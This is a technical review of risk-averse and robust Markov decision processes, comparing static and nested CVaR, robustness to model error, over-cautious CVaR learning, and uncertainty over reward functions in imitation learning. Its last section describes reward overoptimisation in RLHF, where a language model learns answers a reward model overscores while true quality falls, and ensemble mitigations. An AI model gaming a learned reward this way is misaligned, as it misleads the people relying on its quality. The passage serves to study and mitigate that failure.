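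In *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, Bäuerle and Glauner (2020) established a connection of this kind for continuous states and unbounded costs. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (2020) starts from the robust problem and finds that, for suitably chosen sets, this problem is the same as optimising a risk measure of the total cost.

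A ten-step example shows how much the difference between the budgets matters. Suppose each step loses 1 with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and α = 0.1.

| Criterion | Loss over ten steps | Chance of a loss at each step, after the adversary's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.1 |
| Static CVaR | 2.85 | 0.285 on average |
| Nested CVaR | 10 | 1 |

For static CVaR, the worst 10% of runs consist of the 7.0% with three or more losses and 3.0% with exactly two. Their average loss is 2.85. For nested CVaR, the loss makes up the worst 10% of each step's outcomes, so each step counts as a certain loss and the total is 10. The probability of ten losses in a row is one in ten billion. The nested adversary multiplies that probability by ten billion, while the static adversary can multiply it by at most ten.

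Osogami knew that these sets could lead to overly conservative policies. At a small α, the adversary rules out all the good outcomes of a step. Osogami therefore extended the result to weighted averages of CVaR at several levels. With half the weight on the mean and half on the 10% CVaR, the adversary can raise the chance of a loss at each step to at most 0.55, and the nested loss falls from 10 to 5.5, which is still nearly twice the static figure.

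### How far apart static and nested CVaR can be

In *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2011) wanted to know whether nested measures are as conservative as their reputation suggests. Managers they spoke to felt that such measures could be overly conservative, since nesting VaR, for example, produces "extreme quantiles of quantities that are already extreme quantiles". But nobody had established how large the effect was.

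For losses that are never negative, with static CVaR at level α and nested CVaR at levels α₁ to α_T, they report that

nested CVaR ≤ static CVaR × max { 1, α / (α₁ × α₂ × … × α_T) }

and that no smaller factor works for every possible loss. With ten steps and every level at 0.1, the factor is 0.1/0.1¹⁰, or one billion. The ratio in the ten-step example is only 3.5, but a different loss reaches the limit. Suppose the planner pays 1 if all ten steps go wrong and nothing otherwise. Static CVaR values this risk at one billionth, and nested CVaR values it at 1, as if the payment were certain. A planner using nested CVaR would pay almost 1 to insure against it.

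A milder level for each step that fixes this in one problem may not fix it in another. In the original ten-step example, a level of 35% per step brings the nested loss down to the static 2.85. With the payment that falls due only after ten losses, nested CVaR at the same level is still about 3,500 times the static value. To guarantee that the nested figure never exceeds the static one, the step levels must multiply to at least α, which means 79% per step here. The nested loss in the original example is then only 1.26, less than half the static figure.

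Iancu and colleagues also show that nested CVaR can be less cautious than static CVaR at the same level, contrary to what many practitioners believe. One of their examples, with the numbers changed for convenience, has four equally likely branches, each with four equally likely outcomes, and α = 0.75. In two branches every outcome loses 1, and in the other two half the outcomes lose 1 and half lose nothing. Twelve of the sixteen outcomes lose 1, and these are the worst 75%, so the static CVaR loss is 1, while the nested loss is 0.89.

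The reason is the growing budget from the coin example. The static adversary makes the two mixed branches less likely, which lets it double the chance of a loss inside them from 1/2 to 1. The nested adversary can multiply probabilities by at most 4/3 at every step and can't carry unused budget forward, so it can raise the chance of a loss inside a mixed branch only from 1/2 to 2/3. Each adversary has options the other lacks, so neither criterion is always more cautious.

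A planner who wants a time-consistent criterion that never understates the static risk must accept much more caution. Iancu and colleagues prove that enlarging the static uncertainty set until it is rectangular gives the mildest coherent criterion of this kind. For CVaR, this criterion uses the full worst case at every point that a run reaches with probability 1 − α or less. In the ten-step example, that includes every point after the first step, since even a good first result has a probability of only 0.9, so the loss is again 10.

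This happens because the static adversary can put almost all of the probability on runs that avoid a given point and the small remainder on the worst continuation from that point. If a run reaches that point, the worst continuation is then nearly certain. Doing this at one point does the planner almost no harm overall, but a rectangular set has to allow it at every point at once.

### Why so few measures are consistent over time

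Time inconsistency also affects non-rectangular robust problems that don't involve CVaR. In an example that Iancu and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a coin is tossed twice, and its chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, the same for both tosses. The decision-maker loses 100 if the two results differ. Under either chance, the results differ with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the worst-case expected loss at the start is 48. After the first toss, whatever the result, the second has at worst a 60% chance of differing, so the worst-case expected loss rises to 60. Someone who judges by the worst case would therefore prefer the gamble to a sure loss of 50 at the start, but would always prefer the sure loss after one toss.

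A rectangular set removes the inconsistency by letting the coin change between tosses. The worst-case loss is then 60 from the start, so the decision-maker takes the sure loss of 50. This is the umbrella seller's mistake from the section on robust MDPs. The decision-maker's average loss is 2 higher than it needs to be under both of the models they consider possible.

As the previous section noted, the mean and the worst case are the only consistent measures over time among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of returns, so no other measure of this kind avoids the problem. We can see why with a single loss of 1 that occurs with probability p. Let f(p) be the value the measure assigns to this loss. The mean has f(p) = p, the worst case has f(p) = 1 whenever p is above 0, and CVaR at 10% has f(p) = 10p up to a maximum of 1.

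Suppose the loss occurs only if two independent things go wrong, with probabilities p and q, and the planner learns about them one at a time. Once the first has gone wrong, the remaining risk counts as a loss of f(q). At the start, the planner therefore faces a loss of f(q) with probability p, which a coherent measure scores as f(p) × f(q). But the overall probability of the loss is pq, and the score may depend only on that, so

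f(pq) = f(p) × f(q)

CVaR at 10% fails this test. A loss of 1 with a probability of 1% has a CVaR of 0.1, but if the loss depends on two successive events, each with a probability of 10%, calculating CVaR step by step gives 1.

Some cautious measures do pass, such as f(p) = √p, so a second test is necessary. Suppose that either of the two things is enough to cause the loss. The same reasoning then gives

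1 − f(p + q − pq) = (1 − f(p)) × (1 − f(q))

With p = q = 0.5, the square root gives 0.134 on the left of the second equation and 0.086 on the right, so it fails. The first equation requires f to be a power of p, and the only exponents that also satisfy the second are 1, which gives the mean, and 0, which gives the worst case. Every coherent measure between these two is either inconsistent, like static CVaR, or gives a score that depends on when information arrives, like nested CVaR.

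If doubling the return need not double the score, one more family qualifies, the entropic risk measure. For a loss L it is (1/λ) · log E(e^(λL)), where a larger λ means more caution. In the ten-step example with λ = 1, it gives a loss of 1.59 whether the planner applies it to the total or step by step. It also has a robust interpretation, which Osogami works out for MDPs. The adversary may choose any probabilities for events that the nominal model allows, but incurs a penalty that grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that model. The drawback is that the degree of caution depends on the size of the stakes. Doubling each loss from 1 to 2 would more than triple the measured loss, from 1.59 to 4.94.

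### Which model errors CVaR covers

CVaR's adversary can only multiply probabilities, so, as Godbout and Durand note, it cannot affect events with zero probability under the nominal model. Suppose a delivery robot has crossed a bridge 30 times without an accident, and the planner sets the nominal accident probability to the observed frequency, 0. The bridge then counts as perfectly safe under CVaR at every level α, however small. But the data are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a risk of up to 9.5% per crossing. A robust MDP whose uncertainty set limits the total change in the probabilities could include that risk.

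A planner can avoid estimates of exactly zero by starting from a prior that gives every transition some probability. With a uniform prior on the accident rate, the estimate after 30 safe crossings is 1/32, or 3.1%, and a planner using CVaR at α = 10% for a single crossing acts as if the risk were 31%. This is three times the 95% limit, so changing the prior has taken the planner from no protection to a great deal of it.

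Chow and colleagues tested in simulation whether CVaR protects against model errors. A robot had to cross a map of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles, and each move had a 5% chance of going in a random direction. They computed policies on the original map and tested them on 20 altered maps, in which each obstacle had moved to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.5. Out of 400 runs, the policy with the lowest expected cost crashed more than 120 times, while the CVaR policy at α = 11% crashed 5 times. The CVaR policy's successful runs had an average cost only 4% higher.

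The benefit is large and the drawback small, but the equivalence with robustness doesn't explain it. CVaR's adversary can't move an obstacle into a free cell, because a crash there is impossible on the original map. More likely, the CVaR policy kept its distance from obstacles because the robot's movements were unreliable, and the extra room also helped when the obstacles turned out to be somewhere else. A planner can't rely on this when the errors are unlike the noise. The experiment also didn't include a robust MDP, so it can't show whether modelling the map errors directly would have worked better.

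Even when the nominal model gives every event some probability, α does not measure how reliable the estimates are. Suppose a planner estimates a 0.1 chance of loss from either 1 loss in 10 observations or 1,000 losses in 10,000. At 95% confidence, the true chance could be as high as 0.39 in the first case but only 0.105 in the second. To cover exactly these ranges in a single step, α would have to be about 0.25 and 0.95 respectively. More data shrink a confidence set but do not change the size of CVaR's set. An MDP usually contains both well-known and poorly known transitions, and a single α applies the same multiplier to all of them.

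The length of the run also matters, because luck averages out over many steps but an error in the model does not. Suppose again that each step loses 1 with an estimated probability of 0.1, and that the data are consistent with a true probability of up to 0.15. The table compares the robust worst case with CVaR in the nominal model at α = 0.1.

| Number of steps | Mean loss | Static CVaR | Worst case with a loss probability up to 0.15 | Nested CVaR |
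|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.85 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 15.5 | 15 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | about 1,053 | 1,500 | 10,000 |

Over 10 steps, static CVaR is more cautious than the robust criterion. Over 100 steps the two are nearly equal, and over 10,000 steps static CVaR is far less cautious and would cover a true loss probability of no more than about 0.105. This is because static CVaR has a single budget for the whole run, and a small error repeated thousands of times exceeds it. Nested CVaR covers the error at every run length, but it does so by assuming that every step goes wrong. For a long run with a doubtful estimate, the planner would do better to represent the doubt directly, either by giving a range for the probability or by drawing the model from a posterior before applying CVaR.

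## When are CVaR policies too cautious?

A CVaR policy can be too cautious because of the criterion or because of the algorithm used to optimize it. Even a policy that is optimal for CVaR can have a needlessly low average return. The algorithm can also miss a policy with a better CVaR and return an overly cautious one instead. These two problems are easy to confuse because both produce cautious behavior. Nested CVaR adds a third cause, since its caution compounds at every step, but the evidence below is about static CVaR.

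### Rewards that don't count

In the two-step example with α = 0.5, the agent's choice after a first reward of 10 does not affect CVaR. Suppose the agent can also stop and collect nothing more, instead of taking the sure 4 or the gamble. After a first reward of 0, it always gambles.

| Choice after a first 10 | CVaR of the whole run | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 6 | 8 |
| Sure 4 | 6 | 10 |
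| Gamble | 6 | 11 |

CVaR ranks the three policies equally, so an algorithm could return the first one without error. The agent would then give up 3 in average return without gaining any protection.

How often this happens depends on how an algorithm breaks ties. The algorithm of Chow and colleagues breaks them in a way that makes the agent too cautious in runs that have gone well. Once a run is no longer among the worst, the level the algorithm tracks falls to 0, and from then on it minimises the worst possible cost. Rigter and colleagues, in their paper on combining CVaR with expected value, point out that this is needlessly conservative.

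To remedy this, the planner first simulates the CVaR policy many times to estimate its VaR, a threshold on total cost. Then, once a run is safe, it allows an action only if the cost so far plus the highest cost that could follow stays within the threshold. Among the allowed actions, it minimises expected cost. This is more careful than switching to a risk-neutral policy, which could choose an action with a low average cost but a small chance of exceeding the threshold.

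If the estimated threshold is right, the second stage can't worsen the CVaR of the policy it starts from, because it adds no cost above the threshold. This holds even if that policy isn't optimal, which is useful because the first stage relies on the algorithm in which Hau and colleagues found an error.

Rigter and colleagues tested the method over 20,000 runs on each of four problems. The first was stock control over ten periods. The second was a betting game in which the player started with 5 units of money and could place up to ten bets, each with a 70% chance of winning and a 5% chance of a jackpot. In the third, a submarine had 15 steps to find treasure, and in the fourth, a car crossed Los Angeles with journey times based on real traffic data. Adding the second stage left the CVaR unchanged, within sampling error. The table gives average costs. The CVaR policy costs more on average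 than the risk-neutral policy, and the last column shows how much of that difference the second stage removed.

| Problem | α | Standard CVaR method | With second stage | Risk-neutral | Extra cost removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock control | 2% | 286.2 | 250.4 | 235.6 | 71% |
| Stock control | 20% | 272.5 | 250.1 | 235.6 | 61% |
| Betting game | 2% | 95.0 | 95.0 | 58.3 | 0% |
| Betting game | 20% | 83.0 | 75.6 | 58.3 | 30% |
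| Treasure hunt | 2% | 402.7 | 352.1 | 315.2 | 58% |
| Treasure hunt | 20% | 349.5 | 340.1 | 315.2 | 27% |
| Los Angeles | 2% | 167.4 | 164.1 | 120.2 | 7% |
| Los Angeles | 20% | 134.1 | 132.8 | 120.2 | 10% |

The part of the extra cost that was removed had provided no protection, and it ranged from most of the extra cost to none of it. The rest is the cost of protection, which looks low in stock control. There, a cost of 400 corresponds to breaking even, so the risk-neutral policy earns 164 on average but loses 16 on average in the worst 2% of runs. With the second stage, the CVaR policy earns 150 on average and still earns 13 on average in the worst 2%.

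The increase in average journey time is much larger in Los Angeles, where the CVaR policy at α = 2% adds 44 minutes. It also cuts the average of the worst 2% of journeys from 316 minutes to 211. Someone with a flight to catch might accept that trade-off, but a daily commuter probably wouldn't.

In the betting game at α = 2%, the CVaR-optimal policy is never to bet, because the risk-neutral policy loses everything in its worst 2% of runs. The player therefore keeps the initial 5 units, while the risk-neutral policy ends with about 42 on average. A tie-breaking rule can't help, since betting lowers the CVaR. I think the problem is the choice of α. At α = 20%, the player ends with 24 units on average, and even the worst 20% of runs average 8.

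The second stage added between 5% and 30% to the computation time on three of the problems and about 150% on stock control.

### Blindness to success

Unlike the planners above, a reinforcement learning agent usually doesn't know the transition probabilities. A common way to train it is the policy gradient method, which adjusts the policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. After each batch of runs, the algorithm changes the parameters to make the actions from good runs more likely and those from bad runs less likely.

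The standard CVaR version comes from a 2015 paper by Tamar, Glassner and Mannor. From a batch of N runs with returns R₁ to R_N, it computes the α-percentile q and changes the parameters in the direction

(1/(αN)) · Σ (Rᵢ − q) · ∇ log π(actions in run i)

where the sum includes only runs with a return of q or less. The last factor is the change in parameters that makes the actions of run i more likely. Because Rᵢ − q is never positive, each run in the sum makes its own actions less likely. Runs above the percentile have no influence on the direction at all.

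With 400 runs and α = 5%, the algorithm learns from 20 runs and discards 380. This slows learning, and Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) show in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that discarding so many runs can also stop it altogether. They call this problem "blindness to success".

The problem arises when many bad runs have the same return. If this is true of the worst fraction β of a policy's runs, the policy has a β-tail barrier. When β is larger than α, every run in the sum normally has Rᵢ = q, so all the terms are zero and the policy doesn't change, even if a large share of the discarded runs succeeded.

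Greenberg and colleagues prove that escape is very unlikely. If a policy has a β-tail barrier with β > α, the probability that the percentile q rises above the barrier in any of the next n batches is at most

n · e^(−2N(β−α)²)

Suppose α = 5%, β = 25% and N = 400. A typical batch contains about 100 barrier runs, and q rises above the barrier only if the batch contains about 20 or fewer. Otherwise, the policy stays the same and the next batch has the same odds. The probability of escape within a million batches is at most about one in 80 million. Larger batches make this bound smaller, because they are less likely to contain such a small share of barrier runs.

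An exact planner wouldn't get stuck in this way. Small changes to the policy don't affect CVaR at such a point, but a very different policy may still have a much better CVaR.

### The guarded maze

Greenberg and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a maze where reaching the target earns 16 points and each step loses 1, with the total step penalty capped at 32. The short path passes through a zone that has a guard in 20% of runs. The guard takes a random number of points, averaging 32, so crossing the zone loses 6.4 points on average. The extra steps on the long path lose more than that, so the short path is better on average. But the worst 5% of crossings lose about 76 points on average, so the long path is best under CVaR at α = 5%.

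Each agent trained for 250 updates, with 400 runs per update. For comparison, the experiments also included distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average.

| Method | Average return | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| Risk-neutral distributional method | 3 | −73 |
| CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
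| CVaR distributional method | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR (the new method) | 2 | −7 |

Both older CVaR methods learned to avoid the guard and never reach the target, which guarantees a return of −32. However, optimising CVaR doesn't have to sacrifice much average return. CeSoR, in the last row, optimises the same criterion at the same level, and its average return is only 2 points below that of the risk-neutral policy gradient.

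The training records show how the CVaR policy gradient went wrong. At the start, about 70% of runs took the short path and 10% took the long one. As the agent learned to avoid the guard, the share of long-path runs rose to as much as 50%. But none of those runs was ever among the worst 5%, so none affected the policy. After about ten updates, the worst 5% of runs in most batches all returned −32. At one point this barrier of identical returns covered 90% of runs, so the learner would have needed an α above 90%, which is almost risk-neutral, to include any better runs.

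Starting from a trained risk-neutral policy doesn't solve the problem in this maze either, because that policy already prefers the short path.

CeSoR changes the training in two ways. It starts with the CVaR level at 1, which includes every run, and lowers it gradually to α over the first 80% of training. It also makes dangerous conditions, with more guards and higher tolls, more common than they really are, and gives those runs less weight to correct for this. Lowering the level gradually lets the agent learn from long-path runs, while the harder conditions keep it from settling on the short path. Each change failed when Greenberg and colleagues tried it alone. The agent learned the short path with only the gradual level, and got stuck like the standard method with only the harder conditions.

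Two larger experiments gave similar results. In one, a driving game, the agent had to follow an erratic car closely for 30 seconds. The lead car braked hard in only about 4% of runs, and α was 1%. The standard CVaR learner stayed too far back and still had a worse CVaR than the risk-neutral policy. CeSoR's CVaR cost was 28% lower than that of the other methods.

In the other experiment, the agent chose how many computer servers to rent, and demand surged in about one of every 72 runs. The standard CVaR learner rented eight servers at all times, while CeSoR usually rented five and added more when a surge arrived. Compared with the risk-neutral policy, the standard learner lowered the CVaR cost by about a third but raised the average cost by about 60%. CeSoR lowered the CVaR cost by 44% and raised the average cost by only 7%. The eight-server policy was over-cautious in the strictest sense,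 because CeSoR's policy had both a lower CVaR cost and a lower average cost.

Greenberg and colleagues report how much returns varied across test runs but not across repeated training, though returns changed only slightly when they retrained for the driving and server problems. A more serious limitation is that CeSoR needs some control over the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator but impossible if the only data are records of past patients.

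### Caution without any aversion to risk

An agent can also look over-cautious when its objective has no aversion to risk. In *ACREL*, Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021) train an agent against a learned version of the adversary from the dual form of CVaR. If both were perfectly trained, the agent's policy would be CVaR-optimal.

The experiment compared ACReL with IQN-CVaR, a distributional method, on a small grid where the shortest route to the goal runs beside lava. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava, with a penalty of 0.035 for each step, up to a limit of 40 steps. One move in ten is random. Each method was trained ten times for each setting.

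At both α = 1% and α = 100%, ACReL and IQN-CVaR learned paths that stayed slightly further from the lava than the optimal path. CVaR at α = 100% is just the average return, so the excess caution appeared even without risk aversion, and a small α can't be its only cause. At α = 4%, ACReL came closer to the optimal path than IQN-CVaR did.

The reference paths for the two smaller levels are also less certain than they look, because Godbout and colleagues computed them with Chow and colleagues' flawed algorithm. The flaw doesn't affect the comparison at 100%.

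Some training runs failed more badly, with the agent walking to a wall and staying there until time ran out. The table shows how many runs out of ten failed this way.

| Level α | ACReL, 5 million steps | IQN-CVaR, 5 million steps | IQN-CVaR, 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 4% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1% | 1 | 8 | 3 |

Waiting by the wall is a bad choice even for someone who cares only about the worst runs, though it seems extremely cautious. Waiting for forty steps brings a total penalty of 1.4, while walking straight into the lava brings only 1.07. Godbout and colleagues suspect that the agents had trouble exploring, because an agent that knows only its own position has to find the goal by chance the first time, and one that seldom finds it may learn only that lava is bad.

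IQN-CVaR's eight failures at α = 1% suggest that a very small α can make learning harder. With twice as much training, however, it failed no more often at 1% than at 4%.

### Learning from the whole batch

Several methods from 2024 to 2026 try to avoid discarding runs, and they don't require control over the training conditions. In 2024, Luo, Pan and colleagues proposed policy mixtures, which combine an adjustable policy with a risk-neutral one that can learn from all the data. This works best when the cautious and risk-neutral policies would take the same action in most states, as when a driver needs extra care only at a few junctions. In the same year, Kim and Min proposed predicting the probability that a run will end among the worst and weighting its rewards by that probability.

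In *Return Capping*, Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) keep every run but reduce any return above a cap C to C. They prove that if C equals the VaR of the best CVaR policy, any policy that maximises the average capped return also maximises CVaR. The proof splits this average into two parts. The worst fraction α of runs contributes at most α times the best possible CVaR, and the rest contribute at most (1 − α) times the cap. The best CVaR policy reaches both limits, so any other policy with the same capped average must reach them too.

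In the two-step example, the right cap is 10. Gambling after a first 0 gives an average capped return of 8, while taking the sure 4 gives 7, so the learner correctly gambles. After a first 10, the run has reached the cap, and nothing the agent does can improve its score. Return capping makes better use of the data, but further rewards still don't count once a run reaches the cap.

The right cap is also unknown at the start, because it depends on the best policy. Mead and colleagues move the cap towards the current policy's VaR after each update. They also set a minimum for the cap, slightly above the CVaR of a very conservative policy such as never betting, so that learning is less likely to stall.

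This could still trap a learner in an over-cautious policy. Suppose α is 0.45 in the two-step example, where gambling after a first 0 has a CVaR of about 5.6 and the sure option has a CVaR of 4. If the agent starts out gambling less than one time in six, the VaR of its policy is 4, and the cap moves towards 4. With a cap of 4, the sure option is worth 4 and the gamble is worth only 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. The agent then gambles even less, which keeps the cap low. It would prefer the gamble only if the cap were above 6.7, so a minimum slightly above 4 would be too low to change its choice.

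Mead and colleagues report that their method consistently outperforms earlier CVaR policy gradients on betting, driving and maze problems, so this trap may be uncommon in practice. They chose problems where the best CVaR policy differs greatly from the risk-neutral one, which makes these problems hard for policy mixtures.

In *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, Luo and Delage (2026) use the fact that CVaR at 20% is the average of all the percentiles of the return from 0 to 20%. Unlike CVaR, a percentile can be optimised step by step by tracking its level, and the calculation uses every run. They therefore train the agent on a weighted sum of the usual CVaR objective and the average of those percentiles. The two terms are equal, so the weights affect how the agent learns but not which policy is best.

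The experiments compared the methods on three problems where the safe choice was clear, with ten training runs each and only 20 episodes per update. In a maze, the short path crossed a cell with a very noisy reward. In a moon-landing simulation, landing on the right half of the ground added noise to the reward, as did moving too far to the right in a pole-balancing task.

| Method | Maze (α = 10%) | Moon landing (α = 20%) | Pole balancing (α = 20%) |
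|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR policy gradient | No reasonable policy | Learned slowly | Learned slowly, but avoided the noise |
| Predicted tail probability | Improved, then failed | No reasonable policy | High return, often entered the noisy area |
| Return capping | High return, but not always the safe path | High return, but not always on the safe side | High return, often entered the noisy area |
| Policy mixture | Not tested | Slightly better than the CVaR policy gradient | Faster than the CVaR policy gradient, but slower than the others |
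| Quantile gradients | Consistently took the safe path | Landed almost always on the safe side | High return and avoided the noise |

Return capping did well on average return here, and when it failed, it was not cautious enough. It might do better with larger batches. Luo and Delage note that their results may differ from the original papers', partly because they used fewer runs per update and simpler training. They gave return capping the correct cap in the maze, so a badly estimated cap can't explain its result there.

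The noise in the moon-landing and pole-balancing tasks averages zero, so a policy can avoid it without giving up much average return. These experiments test whether a method can find such a policy. They provide little evidence about problems like the Los Angeles journeys, where protection against bad outcomes substantially worsens average performance. Luo and Delage also haven't proved that their percentile updates converge to the best policy from an arbitrary starting point.

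### Caution that paid for itself

The best evidence against the complaint that CVaR policies are too cautious is the robot experiment by Chow and colleagues from the previous section. In 400 runs on altered maps, the CVaR policy crashed 5 times and the risk-neutral policy more than 120 times. Their average costs on successful runs differed by only 4% (18.878 and 18.137).

That 4% understates the length of the detour because the costs are discounted. The start and the destination are 48 moves apart and each move costs 1, yet the average cost was only 18. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, even an endless route would cost only 20. The two averages imply that the cautious route was about ten moves longer, or roughly a fifth, which would matter to an operator whose fuel costs depend on distance.

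But the comparison of successful runs also leaves out the crashes. The planner's penalty for a crash was 40, discounted according to when the crash happened. If a typical crash came after 25 moves, a run that ended in one would have a total cost of about 25.5. The average over all runs would then be about 20.4 for the risk-neutral policy and 19.0 for the CVaR policy. So on the altered maps, the CVaR policy was probably better on average as well as in the worst cases.

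This can happen only when the model is wrong, because under a correct model the risk-neutral policy has the lowest expected cost by definition. A policy that seems over-cautious in the planner's own simulations may therefore not be over-cautious in use. But the experiment's 400 runs used only 20 altered maps, with 20 runs on each, so seven maps with a blocked route could account for more than 120 crashes. The experiment also tested only one original map and one cautious value of α, so it doesn't show whether a milder value would have prevented most of the crashes with a shorter detour.

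## What happens when the reward function is the uncertain part?

So far, the uncertain part of the model has mostly been the transition probabilities. A planner may instead know exactly what each action does, but not how good the results are. A robot that learns a task by watching a person has to infer what the person wanted. A language model trained on human ratings optimises an estimate of what people prefer.

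### Why uncertain rewards are easier to handle

For a given policy, let μ(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. Its return under the reward function r is

R(π, r) = Σ μ(s, a) · r(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. If the transitions are known, the policy alone determines these frequencies, and each reward simply multiplies one of them. A transition probability has a more complicated effect, because it changes how often the policy visits every later state.

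Grand-Clément uses this to maximise the worst-case return over any finite list of reward functions. The planner chooses the visit frequencies and a guarantee t, and maximises t subject to the return being at least t under every reward function on the list. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The set of reward functions doesn't have to be rectangular.

The weather affects what the umbrella and sun-hat trader earns, but the second day follows the first whether it rains or not. She can therefore treat only her rewards as uncertain and find the true worst case of 1 instead of the rectangular worst case of 0.4. Xu and Mannor's trade-off curve was easier to compute for the same reason.

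This advantage can disappear when the transitions are uncertain too. If the reward depends on the next state, the expected reward of a step is a sum of unknown probabilities times unknown rewards. Grand-Clément proves that even computing the worst case of a fixed policy is then NP-hard in general, including for s-rectangular sets.

Worst-case planning again assumes that the agent learns nothing about the true model along the way. This assumption was a serious drawback with the two levers, but it is often accurate here. A robot trained on demonstrations usually receives no true reward while it works, so it cannot find out which reward function is right.

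### How one implausible reward function can dictate the policy

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations. Many reward functions usually fit the same demonstrations, and most earlier work on safety in this field planned for the worst of them:

max over π of [ min over r in 𝓡 of R(π, r) ]

where 𝓡 is the set of reward functions that fit. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, object that this can make a robot avoid an unfamiliar patch of red flooring because it might be lava.

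Suppose a cleaning robot can reach a dirty room across a red floor or a carpet, or it can stay in its dock. Its designers consider 100 reward functions equally likely. In 98 of them both routes are harmless, in one the red floor is dangerous, and in another the carpet is.

| Choice | 98 reward functions | Red floor dangerous | Carpet dangerous | Average | CVaR at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red floor | 10 | −50 | 10 | 9.4 | 7 |
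| Carpet | 6 | 6 | −50 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| Stay in dock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The worst case is −50 for either route and 0 for the dock, so the worst-case robot never cleans. Choosing a route at random doesn't help. The robot would still never clean if each dangerous reward function had a probability of one in a million. If only the reward function in which the carpet is dangerous, which has a probability of 1%, were removed, the robot would take the carpet and get 6 in every remaining case.

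CVaR over the reward functions does take probability into account. At α = 20% the robot crosses the red floor, and it stays in the dock only if α is below 6%.

### Balancing the average and the tail

Brown and colleagues maximise the same kind of mixture that Lobo and colleagues used for uncertain transitions, weighting the average return by w and the CVaR by 1 − w. They calculate both over the posterior distribution of reward functions. With uncertain rewards the problem is still a linear program, and they solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

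They first tested the method on a machine that ages through four states, with uncertain costs for replacing parts and for waiting. The best policy never replaced anything when all the weight was on the average. When all the weight was on CVaR at α = 1%, it always replaced parts in the oldest state and sometimes in the two states before it. Intermediate weights greatly improved CVaR for a small loss of average return. But as in the tests of the VaR update, planning and testing used the same distribution.

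In a second test, a robot saw one demonstration on a grid of red and white cells. The demonstrator kept to the white cells, but the demonstration didn't cover one corner, where the shortest way out crossed red cells. With performance measured relative to the demonstrator, the mixture had both a better average and a better CVaR at α = 5% than LPAL, an established worst-case method. Caution was only part of the reason LPAL did worse. It was also designed to match how often the demonstrator visited each kind of cell, which made its actions so random that it didn't always finish quickly.

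The most cautious policy depended on how Brown and colleagues measured performance. When they applied CVaR to the return itself, the robot took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might also carry a penalty and a longer route crosses more of them. When they applied it to the difference from the demonstrator's return, the robot avoided red completely. Neither policy is safer in general, because the first guards against a low return and the second against doing much worse than the demonstrator.

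A linear program needs a list of states and known transitions. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed et al., 2021) removes both requirements by using policy gradients. After each batch of runs, the learner scores every run under every sampled reward function and gives extra weight to the functions under which the policy does worst. Because the tail consists of reward functions rather than runs, the learner doesn't discard successful runs as the CVaR methods in the previous section did.

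Putting too much weight on the tail still produced a worse policy. In one navigation task, crossing a grey area was good on average but had a 5% chance of being very bad. Training with no weight on the average was unstable, and the resulting policy had both a lower average and a lower CVaR than the policy trained with w = 0.2.

In another task, the robot had to collect rubbish without entering a grey border. It learned from only three comparisons between pairs of demonstrations. The table gives averages per 100-step episode, over ten training runs.

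| Method | What it uses | Rubbish collected | Steps in the grey border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, w = 0.8 and α = 5% | Average and CVaR over reward functions | 8.4 | 0.1 |
| Bayesian REX | Average reward function | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Preference-based learning | Most likely reward function | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Risk-averse imitation | CVaR over runs, with one reward function | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Behavioural cloning | Direct imitation | 3.4 | 2.7 |

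Here the cautious robot did more work than the others. The preferred demonstrations also included more time in the central white area, so the most likely reward function gave a robot some credit for being there, even if it picked nothing up. Other plausible reward functions penalised time in the white area. A robot that had to do well under all the plausible reward functions couldn't rely on waiting there, so it collected rubbish. CVaR over runs didn't help, because it treated a single learned reward function as correct.

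Javed and colleagues report this result for the best of the weights they tried, so someone who had to choose the weight in advance might do worse. In the Atari game Boxing, their method scored 23.9 at its best weight and the next-best method scored 1.7, but this test used only three training runs.

### Language models and learned rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. With enough training, it starts producing answers that the reward model scores too highly. The score keeps rising while the true quality peaks and then falls, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking. Experiments usually measure true quality with a separate and often larger "gold" reward model, because having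 people judge every answer would be too expensive.

One response is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) trained five on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

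Taking the minimum score for each answer is more pessimistic than a robust MDP over the same five reward functions, because the minimum can come from a different reward model for each answer. Suppose one model scores two answers 8 and 2, and another scores them 2 and 8. A policy that gives each answer half the time has an expected score of 5 under either model, so its true worst case is 5. But the minimum for each answer is 2, so training values the policy at 2, which is the same mistake that the trader's rectangular set caused.

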